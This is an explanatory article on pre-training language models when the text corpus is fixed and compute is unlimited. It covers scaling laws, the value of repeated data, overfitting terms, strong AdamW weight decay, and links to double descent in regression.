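# Pre-training language models on a fixed corpus with unlimited compute: regularisation, ensembling and distillation

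## Training when compute grows and the text does not

Pre-training is the first stage in making a language model, in which a neural network learns to predict the text in a very large corpus. Later stages turn the result into an assistant or an agent. Developers have usually improved models by enlarging the network and the corpus together. But the computation used in training ("compute") has been growing several-fold every year, while the stock of human-written text grows by a few per cent. Researchers have therefore begun to study how good a model can get in the limiting case where the corpus is fixed and compute is unlimited.

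Most research on this problem relies on three methods. Regularisation keeps the model from simply memorising the corpus. Ensembling trains many models on the same text and averages their predictions. Distillation then trains a single new model on the output of others, to preserve the gain in a model small enough to use. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) combined all three, and most later work starts from its experiments.

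### Tokens, loss and perplexity

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates that one token is about 0.8 of an English word. At each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The network's parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine these probabilities. During training, an algorithm compares the prediction with the token that follows and adjusts the parameters to make that token slightly more probable.

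An epoch is one full pass over the corpus. Unique tokens are the tokens in the corpus, counted once regardless of how many epochs the model trains for. A model trained for eight epochs on a corpus of 200 million tokens processes 1.6 billion tokens, but only 200 million of them are unique.

The usual measure of quality is the loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token:

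$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Validation loss is this quantity measured on text that comes from the same source as the training text but was not used in training, and lower is better. The main danger in training a large model on many passes over a small corpus is overfitting, where validation loss rises while training loss keeps falling.

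Small differences in loss are easier to interpret as perplexity, which is e raised to the loss and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing among. A loss of 3.5 nats corresponds to a perplexity of 33.1, and a loss of 3.4 to 30.0. A drop of 0.1 nats cuts perplexity by about 9.5% whatever the starting loss, which means the model gives the correct token about 10.5% more probability on (geometric) average. No model can bring the loss to zero, because text is partly unpredictable even to an ideal reader.

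### Compute and the Chinchilla rule

Training compute is a count of arithmetic operations (FLOP). A standard approximation is

$$C \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens processed}.$$

The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The network performs about two, one multiplication and one addition, to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Repeated tokens take as much compute as new ones, so a model with 300 million parameters needs about 3.6 × 10^17 FLOP to read 200 million tokens once, and sixteen times that for sixteen passes.

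The best-known advice on how to spend compute comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They took a fixed budget C and asked how to divide it between a larger model and more text. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted the formula

$$L(N,D) = E_0 + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

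where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The first term stands for the unpredictability of text itself, the second for the cost of a finite model, and the third for the cost of finite training. Minimising this under the constraint 6ND = C gives the best N and D for each budget. Their three ways of estimating the answer agreed that both should grow at about the same rate, each roughly with the square root of compute. In practice this comes to about 20 tokens per parameter. A model of one billion parameters should get 20.2 billion tokens.

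"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" tested the prediction by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with four times as many parameters trained on about a fifth as much text, and did better on nearly every task.

Training on 20 tokens per parameter is good advice when compute is limited and text is plentiful. Under a fixed compute budget, a larger model has to train on less text. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise describes the 20-to-1 ratio as optimal only for a fixed training budget. When the corpus is fixed and compute is unlimited, this trade-off disappears because a larger model can still train on all the text.

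With the corpus fixed, as N grows without limit, the second term of the fitted formula vanishes and the loss settles at E₀ + B/D^β. Villalobos and colleagues ran a version of this calculation for a corpus of 300 trillion tokens and found that enlarging the model alone gave the equivalent of about two more orders of magnitude of compute-optimal scaling before the gains stopped. They call this a toy model, and one reason to distrust it here is that Hoffmann and colleagues trained every model on less than one epoch of data. Their D therefore counts both tokens processed and unique tokens, and the formula has no term that could make the loss rise through overfitting.

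### How fast each side grows

Kim and colleagues motivate their work by noting that compute spent on pre-training grows by a factor of about 4 each year, while web text grows by a factor of about 1.03. Both figures are based on 2024 publications from the research group Epoch AI.

The estimated growth rate of compute has stayed about the same or risen slightly. In May 2024, Epoch AI estimated that training compute for notable and frontier models was growing by a factor of 4 to 5 a year. Its *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, gives a factor of 5 a year for frontier language models since 2020, equivalent to doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% confidence interval is 4 to 6, so the older estimate is still just inside it.

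Growth in training compute may slow for two reasons. Longer training runs supplied about a third of the growth since 2018, and Epoch AI argues that runs beyond about nine months stop making economic sense, a limit it expects frontier developers to reach around 2027. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter also now grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, down from roughly 6 in 2023. But even if training compute grew by only a factor of 2.5 a year, it would increase almost a hundredfold in five years, while the amount of text, growing by a factor of 1.03 a year, would increase by 16%.

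The figure for text is much less certain. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the indexed web held about 510 trillion tokens in 2024, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. The amount of plain text on an average web page has grown by 2 to 4% a year, which fits a factor of 1.03, but the number of pages is hard to estimate. Google's index has stayed about the same size for a decade, perhaps because old pages disappear as fast as new ones arrive, or because Google caps it. They estimate that the total amount of text grows by 0 to 10% a year. Even 10% is far below the growth rate of compute, so the uncertainty matters little for the argument.

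In 2024, developers had not yet used most of the available text, so its slow growth did not yet limit them. The largest datasets with published sizes held 10 to 15 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues estimate the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens (90% interval 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion), which excludes low-quality pages and allows for training on good ones several times. Dataset sizes had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, and at that rate developers would use up the stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. Another Epoch AI estimate has language datasets growing faster, by a factor of 3.7 a year.

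The premise of fixed text is a forecast about public human writing, and developers have ways to ease the shortage. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that private messages and closed platforms could postpone it by about a year and a half, if developers could use them legally and without violating privacy. They thought model-generated text was more promising, though the evidence in 2024 was mixed outside fields like mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. They also suggest improving data efficiency with methods that learn more from the same text, which the fixed-corpus experiments test.

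### The objective

Kim and colleagues state the problem as a minimisation. In slightly simplified notation,

$$L^*_D = \min_{H}\; L\big(\mathrm{Train}(D, H)\big)$$

Here D is the number of unique tokens, Train is the procedure that turns the corpus into a model, L is validation loss, and H is the set of all choices the developer makes, including the number of parameters, the number of epochs, the learning rate (how far each step moves the parameters) and the weight decay (a small shrinking of every parameter at each step). Unlike the Chinchilla problem, this one has no constraint on compute. It also doesn't count the compute needed to run the finished model, so a very large model is better than a small one if its loss is even slightly lower.

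There is a wrinkle in writing "min". If the loss keeps falling as the model grows, no finite model attains the minimum, and every result is beatable by a larger one. Kim and colleagues deal with this by fitting a curve to the models they can train and reading off where it is heading. The curve is a power law with a floor:

$$L(N) = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + E$$

E is the asymptote, the loss that the curve approaches as N goes to infinity. The exponent a sets how fast the loss approaches E, since each doubling of N divides the remaining gap by 2^a. If A = 0.1, a = 1 and E = 3.0, with N in billions, a model with half a billion parameters has a loss of 3.2, one with a billion has 3.1 and one with two billion has 3.05. Even unlimited compute could then lower the loss by only another 0.05. With the exponent of 0.34 that Hoffmann and colleagues found for model size, halving the gap would take nearly eight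 times the parameters.

Whereas the E₀ of the Chinchilla formula is the lowest loss possible with an unlimited model and unlimited text, E is the limit for an unlimited model trained on one corpus with one recipe. A better recipe can lower E, which makes E a natural basis for comparing recipes. With enough compute, the recipe with the lower asymptote reaches the lower loss, even if it does worse at every size that anyone can train today. The same curve works with the number of models in an ensemble in place of N. However, the asymptote describes a model nobody has trained, and its reliability depends on a handful of fitted points.

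Losses from different recipes are easier to compare when converted into amounts of text. A recipe's data efficiency is the number of unique tokens a stated baseline would need to reach the same loss, divided by the number the recipe used. A recipe with a data efficiency of 2 at 200 million tokens matches the loss the baseline would reach with 400 million. Data efficiency, too, is estimated from a fitted curve, in this case the baseline's loss as a function of corpus size.

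### The shared test bed

Kim and colleagues use the same set-up for all their main experiments. They train on 200 million tokens (about 160 million words) from DCLM, an open collection of filtered web text, and use a separate set of 4 million tokens for validation in every experiment. The models are transformers in the style of Meta's Llama family. They come in four sizes and predict each token from up to 4,096 tokens of context.

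| Parameters | Width | Layers | Multiple of the Chinchilla size for 200M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150M | 512 | 6 | 15 |
| 300M | 768 | 12 | 30 |
| 600M | 1,024 | 24 | 60 |
| 1.4B | 2,048 | 16 | 140 |

The four models differ in shape as well as size. The largest is wider than the 600M model but has fewer layers, because the team used a preset from its software. The small models also have most of their parameters outside the layers. Going by the published dimensions, the six layers of the 150M model have only about 23 million parameters, so the rest must be in the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. From the smallest model to the largest, the total number of parameters grows about ninefold, while the number in the layers grows about fortyfold. These differences make it harder to interpret an exponent from a curve fitted to these four models.

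Training uses AdamW, the customary optimiser for language models, which adapts the step size for each parameter and applies weight decay as a separate operation. The learning rate rises over the first 1% of a run and then falls along a cosine curve to zero. Each run has a schedule matched to its length, and the main comparisons use only the final loss. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that the loss partway through a longer schedule is higher than the final loss of a run planned to stop at that point. The text comes in the same order in every epoch to reduce randomness between runs, though Kim and colleagues concede that a fresh order each time might have worked better.

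A corpus of 200 million tokens is tens of thousands of times smaller than the largest current ones, and Slowrun, a public benchmark for the same problem, allows only 100 million. A small corpus makes it practical to imitate a future in which compute is abundant relative to text, which requires models far larger than Chinchilla's rule would allow. Under that rule, a corpus this size calls for a model of 10 million parameters. A 1.4B model is 140 times that size but still needs little enough compute to train repeatedly with different settings. The same ratio on 15 trillion tokens would require about 105 trillion parameters, and a single pass would take about 9 × 10^27 FLOP, nearly twenty times the compute of the largest training run that Epoch AI lists, xAI's Grok 4.

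This choice relies on the assumption that the ratio of compute to text is what matters, and that a small model with far more compute than its corpus would normally call for behaves like a large one at the same ratio. Kim and colleagues partly tested this by repeating their main comparisons at 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens. The largest of these corpora is still about ten thousand times smaller than the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3.

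## What repeating the text and enlarging the model achieve

The simplest ways to spend more compute on a fixed corpus are to train for more epochs and to use a larger model. With the usual training settings, both lower the validation loss at first but eventually raise it.

### What a repeated token is worth

Until 2023, most developers of large language models trained for a single epoch, and some researchers advised against repeating text at all. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) measured how much repetition harms performance. They trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on parts of C4, a filtered web corpus, for up to 1,500 epochs.

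One set of runs held compute fixed and varied how much of the text was new. A model with 8.7 billion parameters processed 178 billion tokens in each run. Its final loss was only 0.5% higher after four epochs on 44 billion unique tokens than after one epoch on 178 billion. Smaller models trained for up to four epochs also did about as well on benchmark tasks as models trained on fresh text.

To predict the effect of more epochs, they modified the Chinchilla formula. They assumed that each pass teaches the model a fixed fraction of what it has not yet learned from the text, so each repetition is worth a little less than the one before. Adding up the passes gives a geometric series, which they approximate as

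$$D' = U + U R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)$$

Here U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of repetitions (epochs minus one). D′ is the effective data, the number of fresh tokens that would be worth as much if the model read them once. The constant R\* sets how fast the value of repetition decays, and was about 15.4 in their runs. After R\* repetitions, one more pass is worth 1/e, or about 37%, of a pass over fresh text.

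For a corpus of 200 million tokens, four epochs means R = 3, so e^(−3/15.4) ≈ 0.823 and D′ is 200 million × (1 + 15.4 × 0.177), or about 745 million. The model processes 800 million tokens, and they are worth as much as 745 million fresh ones, or 93%. Sixteen epochs process 3.2 billion tokens, which are worth 2.1 billion fresh ones. Sixty-four epochs process 12.8 billion, which are worth 3.2 billion. This is close to the upper limit on D′, which is 16.4 times the corpus, or about 3.3 billion.

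Muennighoff and colleagues treat model size the same way. They start from the size that would be compute-optimal for one epoch, about 0.051 parameters per unique token, and let the value of extra parameters decay with a constant of 5.3. The effective number of parameters therefore cannot exceed 6.3 times the starting size. For 200 million unique tokens, the starting size is 10 million parameters and the limit is 64 million. The effective size of a model with 300 million parameters is at that limit, so the formula predicts that a model with 1.4 billion would do no better.

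### Why the formula cannot show overfitting

Effective data and effective parameters only grow as epochs and parameters are added, so the predicted loss can level off but cannot rise. Yet Muennighoff and colleagues found that, on 100 million tokens, too many epochs or too many parameters raised the loss. Their formula also badly underestimated the final loss of models trained for 44 epochs.

They left most of these overfitted runs out of the fit, which used 182 runs. They also tried a formula that, unlike the first, allows the loss to rise, and fitted it to 296 runs, including the overfitted ones. It matched the early gains from repetition less well, so they kept the first formula.

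Their defence was that a developer can always avoid the rise by stopping earlier or using a smaller model. They also suspected that poor training settings caused the rise, and that with better regularisation the loss would level off. This is reasonable for planning a run with a limited budget. But a formula fitted this way cannot locate the point where more compute starts to raise the loss, and with unlimited compute that point determines the lowest loss the recipe can reach.

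### The standard recipe on 200 million tokens

Kim and colleagues repeated the text and enlarged the model as their baseline. This standard recipe keeps weight decay at the usual 0.1 and tunes the learning rate and the number of epochs separately for each model size. They tried only epoch counts that were powers of two, so they know the best count only roughly.

At 300 million parameters, validation loss falls as the number of epochs increases to 8, then rises. Loss also falls and then rises as the model gets larger, even when the number of epochs is tuned for each size. The model with 1.4 billion parameters does slightly worse than the one with 600 million, and a tenfold increase in parameters lowers the loss by less than 0.1 nats. The recipe's lowest loss is about 3.75, a perplexity of 42.5.

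Training loss is fairly direct evidence that overfitting is the cause, because it keeps falling with more epochs after validation loss has started to rise. Comparing model sizes is harder because the best number of epochs is 8 for the two smaller models and 4 for the two larger ones, so the larger models get less training. But when Kim and colleagues trained all four sizes for 4 epochs, training loss fell steadily with size while validation loss still rose.

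Kim and colleagues concede that their largest model, at 1.4B parameters, may have done poorly partly because it had fewer, wider layers. It had the same shape at all four corpus sizes they tried, and the 600M model beat it each time, but only by about 0.02 nats or less.

A difference in shape can easily change the loss by that much. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (Yang, Miao and Bordelon, 2026) compared two models with about 170 million parameters on the same 100 million tokens. The one with 24 narrow layers reached a loss of 3.86, and the one with 6 wide layers reached 3.92. So the small gap between the 600M and 1.4B models is weak evidence that the larger one overfits more. The training losses are better evidence, and so is the large improvement in the 1.4B model once Kim and colleagues raised its weight decay.

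### Where the minimum lies

Yang and colleagues mapped the U-shaped validation curve in more detail, using FineWeb, another filtered web corpus. They trained without weight decay and at a constant learning rate, so they could read the whole curve from a single run. They measured single models before turning to their main subject, ensembles, which reduce the curve's late rise.

One experiment trained 18 models on 100 million tokens. The models had 11 million to 680 million parameters, not counting the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. The best stopping point fell from 21 epochs for the smallest models to 6 for the largest. A second experiment fixed the model size at 85 million parameters and varied the corpus size. The best stopping point was about 14 epochs for 10 million tokens and 9 for 100 million.

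Larger models still reached a slightly lower loss if training stopped at the minimum. In the fitted curves, using ten times as many parameters removes about 5% of the loss above an estimated floor of 1.25 nats, or roughly 0.14 nats on this corpus. Using ten times as much text removes about a third of the loss above that floor. Kim and colleagues also found a small gain from a model ten times larger.

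Training past the minimum can raise loss sharply when the corpus is very small. *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) includes a baseline model with 134 million parameters trained on 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text. Its loss was lowest, at 4.97, after about five epochs and had risen to 7.80 after 32, which took perplexity from 144 to about 2,400. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) also reports that loss rose after too many repetitions, whereas formulas based on the decaying value of repeated data predict a plateau.

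Studies disagree about whether a larger corpus tolerates more epochs or fewer. In Yang and colleagues' sweep the best number fell as the corpus grew. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) argues for the opposite, as its title indicates, mainly from a mathematical analysis of linear regression. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) also points the other way. It fits the best number of epochs as

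$$\text{epochs} \approx 4.5\left(\frac{U}{N}\right)^{0.51}$$

where N is the number of parameters, so quadrupling the corpus roughly doubles the number of useful epochs.

The models trained on the smallest corpora may have needed extra epochs to get enough training steps. Yang and colleagues updated the parameters once per 131,072 tokens, so an epoch over 10 million tokens is only 76 steps, and 14 epochs are about 1,070. On 100 million tokens, 9 epochs are about 6,900 steps.

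In all of these sweeps, larger models overfit sooner, but the epoch counts do not transfer well between set-ups. For 300 million parameters and 200 million tokens, the formula above gives about 4 epochs, while Kim and colleagues found 8. Muennighoff and colleagues found 59 epochs best for a model with 146 million parameters trained on 100 million tokens. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, models with 14 to 59 million parameters showed no clear rise in loss even after 64 epochs. These studies differ in text, learning rate and schedule, any of which could move the minimum.

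### A law with an overfitting term

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, put the rise into the formula. They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion tokens of FineWeb, for up to 16 epochs. First they fitted the Chinchilla formula to the runs with a single epoch. Then they used it to predict the other runs as though every repeated token were new, and studied how far the real loss exceeded the prediction. The excess grew with the number of repetitions and with model size, and shrank with a larger corpus. The simplest version of their law is

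$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{\left(U(1+R)\right)^{\beta}} + P\,R\,\frac{N}{U}$$

In the third term, a repeated token lowers the loss as much as a fresh one. The last term is the loss added by overfitting, and P is the overfitting coefficient. On FineWeb, P is about 0.023, so each extra epoch adds about that many nats to the loss of a model with as many parameters as unique tokens.

The U-shaped curve comes from adding the last two terms. For 300 million parameters and 200 million tokens, the fitted constants give a data term of 1.41 nats after one epoch, 0.58 after eight and 0.43 after sixteen. The overfitting term grows from zero to 0.24 and then 0.52 at the same points. The sum falls from 1.41 to 0.82 and then rises to 0.95, with its minimum at about 7.4 epochs.

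The same calculation for all four of Kim and colleagues' model sizes gives a rough check on the law, since they used different text and tuned the learning rate separately:

| Parameters | Best number of epochs from Lovelace and colleagues' constants | Best number of epochs found by Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 150M | 12.0 | 8 |
| 300M | 7.4 | 8 |
| 600M | 4.5 | 4 |
| 1.4B | 2.5 | 4 |

Given that Kim and colleagues tried only powers of two, this is good agreement.

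A more flexible version has four fitted constants in the overfitting term, which becomes

$$P\,R^{1.68}\left(\frac{N}{U^{0.64}}\right)^{1.35}$$

with a different value of P. The exponent of 1.68 means that each extra epoch does more damage than the last. With these constants, the four model sizes in the table differ by less than 0.1 nats when each trains for its best number of epochs. This is another sign that enlarging the model gains little under the standard recipe.

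Both versions of the overfitting law fit much better than Muennighoff and colleagues' 2023 formula. In Lovelace and colleagues' runs with repeated text, the 2023 formula accounts for 58% of the variation in loss, the simple version of the law for 95% and the flexible version for 99%. The ranking was the same on FineWeb-Edu, a subset of more educational pages, where P was 0.022. On Muennighoff and colleagues' own runs of up to 64 epochs, the figures were 87%, 94% and 96%.

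However, P fitted to those older runs is only 0.0029, an eighth of the FineWeb value, which is consistent with their tolerance of far more epochs. P therefore depends on the whole training set-up and has to be measured again when the set-up changes. For example, Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cuts P by about 70%.

Other laws from 2026 are also meant to improve on the 2023 formula. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) has its own overfitting term, and the SoftQ law in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) makes the value of extra parameters depend on the amount of text.

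### Larger models or more epochs?

The scaling laws differ on how to divide a compute budget between model size and epochs. Under the Chinchilla formula, if repeated tokens are counted as new, the best number of epochs keeps rising as compute grows. For the same corpus, Muennighoff and colleagues' published formula leads to smaller models trained for more epochs than Chinchilla's does. Under Lovelace and colleagues' law, the best number of epochs starts to fall once the budget is large enough, and the extra compute should go into a larger model.

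They tested this by training the model that each law picked for three combinations of corpus and budget. The table gives the perplexity each one reached:

| Unique tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Chinchilla formula | Muennighoff and colleagues | Lovelace and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250M | 5 × 10^18 | 25.3 (280M, 12 epochs) | 23.9 (500M, 7 epochs) | 22.9 (700M, 5 epochs) |
| 500M | 1 × 10^19 | 19.0 (390M, 8 epochs) | 18.7 (550M, 6 epochs) | 18.5 (700M, 5 epochs) |
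| 500M | 2 × 10^19 | 20.4 (700M, 10 epochs) | 19.3 (950M, 7 epochs) | 17.7 (2.2B, 3 epochs) |

Their law did best each time, though the differences in the second row are small. With 500 million tokens, doubling the compute worsened the results under both other laws.

Lovelace and colleagues attribute the disagreement with the 2023 advice to the constants behind that advice. Muennighoff and colleagues had fitted the underlying Chinchilla formula to data points from Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments, and it accounted for only 71% of the variation in their own single-epoch runs. When Lovelace and colleagues refitted the formula to those runs, it accounted for 99%. The decay in the value of extra parameters then almost disappeared, and the advice reversed to favour larger models.

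This explains the formula, but one of the older experiments still supports the older advice. Muennighoff and colleagues trained the model their formula recommended for 25 billion unique tokens. It had 27% fewer parameters than the model recommended by the Chinchilla scaling law, and it reached a lower loss with the same compute. Their corpus was fifty times the largest in the table, and both models had far fewer parameters than the corpus had tokens. The newer advice is best supported for models with more parameters than their corpus has tokens, which is also the case that matters most when compute is unlimited.

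At a weight decay of 0.1, adding compute eventually stops lowering perplexity, even when it is divided the better way. For 250 million tokens and a budget of 10^19 FLOP, Lovelace and colleagues' law gave a model with 3 billion parameters trained for 2 epochs. That model reached a perplexity of 23.1, no better than the 700M model with half the compute. On 500 million tokens, a 5B model trained with 3 × 10^19 FLOP reached 18.2, worse than the 17.7 of the 2.2B model in the table.

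## Much stronger weight decay

The standard recipe keeps weight decay at 0.1, a default that Kim and colleagues trace to the 2020 GPT-3 paper. When they tuned it together with the learning rate and the number of epochs, the best value was 8 to 32 times higher. With this regularised recipe, each larger model reached a lower validation loss.

### How weight decay makes old updates fade

At each step, training computes a gradient, which gives the direction and steepness of the change in loss for each parameter. AdamW keeps a running average of the gradient g and another of its square:

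$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

It corrects both averages for having started at zero (the hats below), then divides the first by the square root of the second. The result is an update u of roughly similar size for every parameter. Weight decay enters in the last line:

$$u_t = \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\varepsilon}, \qquad \theta_t = (1-\eta_t\lambda)\,\theta_{t-1} - \eta_t u_t$$

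Here θ is a parameter, η is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Each step first shrinks the parameter, including what earlier updates contributed to it, by the fraction ηλ and then adds the new update. With a constant learning rate, an update from k steps ago has shrunk to (1 − ηλ)^k, or about e^(−kηλ), of its original size.

*How to set AdamW's weight decay* (Wang and Aitchison, 2024) describes the parameters as an exponential moving average of past updates. The average has a timescale of 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. After that many steps, 37% of an update remains. Stronger decay shortens the timescale, so past updates fade faster.

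Kim and colleagues' corpus has about 209 million tokens, which they round to 200 million. Each batch has 64 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or 262,144 tokens in total, so an epoch takes about 800 steps. At a learning rate of 0.003, a weight decay of 0.1 gives a memory of about 3,300 steps, or four epochs. A weight decay of 1.6 gives about 210 steps, or a quarter of an epoch.

This suggests why strong decay limits memorisation. The text comes in the same order every epoch, so 800 steps separate two readings of the same passage. With a decay of 0.1, 79% of the update from the first reading remains at the second, compared with only 2% at a decay of 1.6. At the stronger decay, the model loses almost all of what it learned from a single passage before seeing it again, but it keeps relearning patterns found throughout the corpus. This is an interpretation of the arithmetic and has not been tested directly.

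These figures also depend on the learning-rate schedule. *Straight to Zero* (2025) describes 1/(ηλ) as only a rough timescale, and the learning rate in these runs falls to zero, so updates fade more slowly as training goes on. In a 16-epoch run with a decay of 1.6, updates from the last 27% of training keep at least 37% of their size at the end. With a decay of 0.1, this holds for the last 75%. The sixteenfold difference in decay therefore changes the length of the memory at the end of training by less than a factor of three.

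The calculation assumes that the software multiplies the decay by the learning rate. According to the documentation of Optax, a library of optimisers, both Optax and PyTorch do this, whereas the original AdamW paper left out the base learning rate. Kim and colleagues used the Marin training framework, which supports Optax, and the worked example in Marin's *How to Add a New Optimizer* also adds the decay term before multiplying by the learning rate. The tuned values also support the assumption, because under the original convention a decay of 3.2 would subtract 3.2 times each parameter at every full-size step, and training would diverge.

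Wang and Aitchison show that the usual explanation of weight decay, that it favours small parameters, which generalise better, is incomplete. They consider networks whose output stays the same when all the weights are multiplied by a constant, so the size of the weights has no effect of its own. They prove that the course of training in such a network depends only on the product ηλ at each step and on the size of the first step relative to the initial weights. Transformers have this property only in part, so both explanations may apply to them.

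### Tuning three settings together

The best weight decay depends on the learning rate and the number of epochs, so Kim and colleagues searched over all three for each model size. They allowed learning rates of 1 or 3 times a power of ten, epoch counts that were powers of two, and weight decays of either zero or 0.1 times a power of two.

Kim and colleagues started each search from a best guess and trained its six neighbours, the combinations in which one setting moves up or down by one step. If a neighbour did better, they moved to it and repeated this. They stopped when no neighbour did better, and called the resulting combination locally optimal. They capped the learning rate at 0.003, the decay at 6.4 and the epochs at 64, and only three searches reached a cap. The whole study, including the ensembles and distillation, took about 2,000 runs, and they have published the logs.

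Changing two settings at once could still improve on a locally optimal combination. This is plausible because learning rate and weight decay act partly through their product. Kim and colleagues saw no such case in early experiments, and if they did miss a better combination, the regularised recipe would be slightly better than they report.

The search found these settings for 200 million tokens. The last two columns give 1/(ηλ) at the peak learning rate, calculated from the published settings:

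| Parameters | Weight decay | Epochs | Learning rate | Memory, regularised recipe (steps) | Memory, standard recipe (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150M | 0.8 | 16 | 0.003 | 420 | 3,300 |
| 300M | 1.6 | 16 | 0.003 | 210 | 10,000 |
| 600M | 3.2 | 8 | 0.001 | 310 | 10,000 |
| 1.4B | 3.2 | 8 | 0.001 | 310 | 33,000 |

The standard runs last only 3,200 to 6,400 steps, so for the three larger models the memory is longer than the whole run, and a decay of 0.1 has very little effect. With stronger decay, the best number of epochs doubled at every size, and the best learning rate rose for the 300M and 1.4B models.

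With these settings, loss falls steadily with model size. The fitted curve, with N in billions of parameters, is

$$L(N) = \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}} + 3.43$$

The asymptotic loss of 3.43 corresponds to a perplexity of 30.9, compared with 42.5 for the standard recipe's best loss of 3.75. The standard recipe would need 2.29 times as much text to reach 3.43. That figure assumes an infinitely large model, but the standard recipe would still need 2.09 times as much text to match the 1.4B model that Kim and colleagues trained, so most of the gain doesn't depend on extrapolating the curve.

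According to the fitted curve, the 1.4B model is already within 0.04 nats of the asymptote, and each doubling of model size would roughly halve that gap, so a much larger model would lower the loss only slightly. However, the curve has three constants fitted to only four points. The published constants, which are rounded, give a loss of 3.60 for the 300M model, whose actual loss was 3.57. The exponent was also close to 1 at the three larger corpus sizes, which gives the fit some support.

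Kim and colleagues also tested whether they could reuse a setting tuned on their smallest model, which had 150M parameters. When they kept its weight decay of 0.8 at every size and retuned the learning rate and number of epochs, loss no longer fell steadily as the model grew. When they instead kept its 16 epochs and retuned the weight decay and learning rate, loss levelled off much sooner than when they retuned all three. A developer who reused either setting could wrongly conclude that larger models had stopped helping.

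These settings are best for a model used alone, but members of a large ensemble generally do better with half the weight decay and twice as many epochs.

Kim and colleagues also found that smaller batches gave a lower loss in one-epoch runs with a weight decay of 0.1. They settled on 64 sequences, the smallest batch practical on their hardware. Developers usually choose large batches to keep the hardware busy, which is a poor reason when compute is unlimited. However, the comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of small batches, because the learning rate was 0.003 for every batch size. The runs with larger batches took fewer steps, without a higher learning rate to compensate.

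### Why strong decay looks worse until late in training

For most of a run, a model with strong weight decay has a higher loss than one with weak decay. Kim and colleagues compared their best 300M run at a decay of 0.1 with their best at 1.6. At 1.6, training and validation loss both fell much more slowly at first, then dropped rapidly near the end and finished lower. The same happened when they raised only the decay and kept the other settings that were best for 0.1.

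The moving average may explain why the strongly decayed model improves late in the run. At the peak learning rate, its parameters reflect only the last few hundred updates. Each update comes from a small batch, so the average is noisy. As the learning rate falls, each new update changes the parameters less, and the average covers more updates. With a fifth of the run left, the learning rate is a tenth of its peak, and the averaging window has grown from about 210 steps to about 2,100. The noise then averages out and the loss drops. A developer who compared the runs halfway through would therefore reject the better setting.

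### Double descent and the theory of regression

Kim and colleagues link their result to the theory of regression, where adding parameters can also raise the loss on new data. In a pattern called double descent, the loss falls, rises to a peak and then falls again as the model grows. In linear regression, the peak comes when there are about as many coefficients as training examples. The model then has just enough freedom to fit every example exactly, including the noise, which can require very large coefficients.

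Ridge regression, the standard remedy, adds a penalty of k times the sum of the squared coefficients. Suppose that the training examples vary by an amount s along some direction. Ordinary least squares multiplies the noise in that direction by 1/s, whereas ridge regression multiplies it by

$$\frac{s}{s^2+k}$$

If s is 0.01, least squares magnifies the noise 100 times, while a penalty of k = 0.01 reduces that factor to about 1. The penalty also shrinks the true signal, multiplying it by s²/(s² + k), so the best k is a compromise that depends on the noise and the size of the model.

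The theoretical papers that Kim and colleagues cite show that, if k is optimal for each model size, the peak disappears and the loss only falls as the model grows. The argument is simple when the true coefficients follow a bell curve with the same spread in every direction. Ridge regression with the best k then makes the best possible prediction from the available data. A larger model has access to more variables, and the best prediction from more information cannot be worse on average.

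The theory predicts a steady fall only if the regularisation is retuned for each model size. This matches the experiments, where the fall was steady with a tuned weight decay but not with a fixed decay of 0.1 or 0.8.

The theory does not prove that the same happens in a transformer, whose output is not a linear function of its parameters and whose loss is not a squared error. AdamW's decay also differs from a ridge penalty. The gradient of a penalty added to the loss would be divided by √v, so parameters with large gradients would shrink less, whereas AdamW shrinks every parameter it decays by the same fraction. The standard recipe's loss also rises only slightly at 1.4B, with no sign of a second descent. The theory makes the steady fall less surprising, but the evidence for that fall in language models is experimental, and the theory does not predict the values 1.02 and 3.43.

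### How the best decay changes with model and corpus

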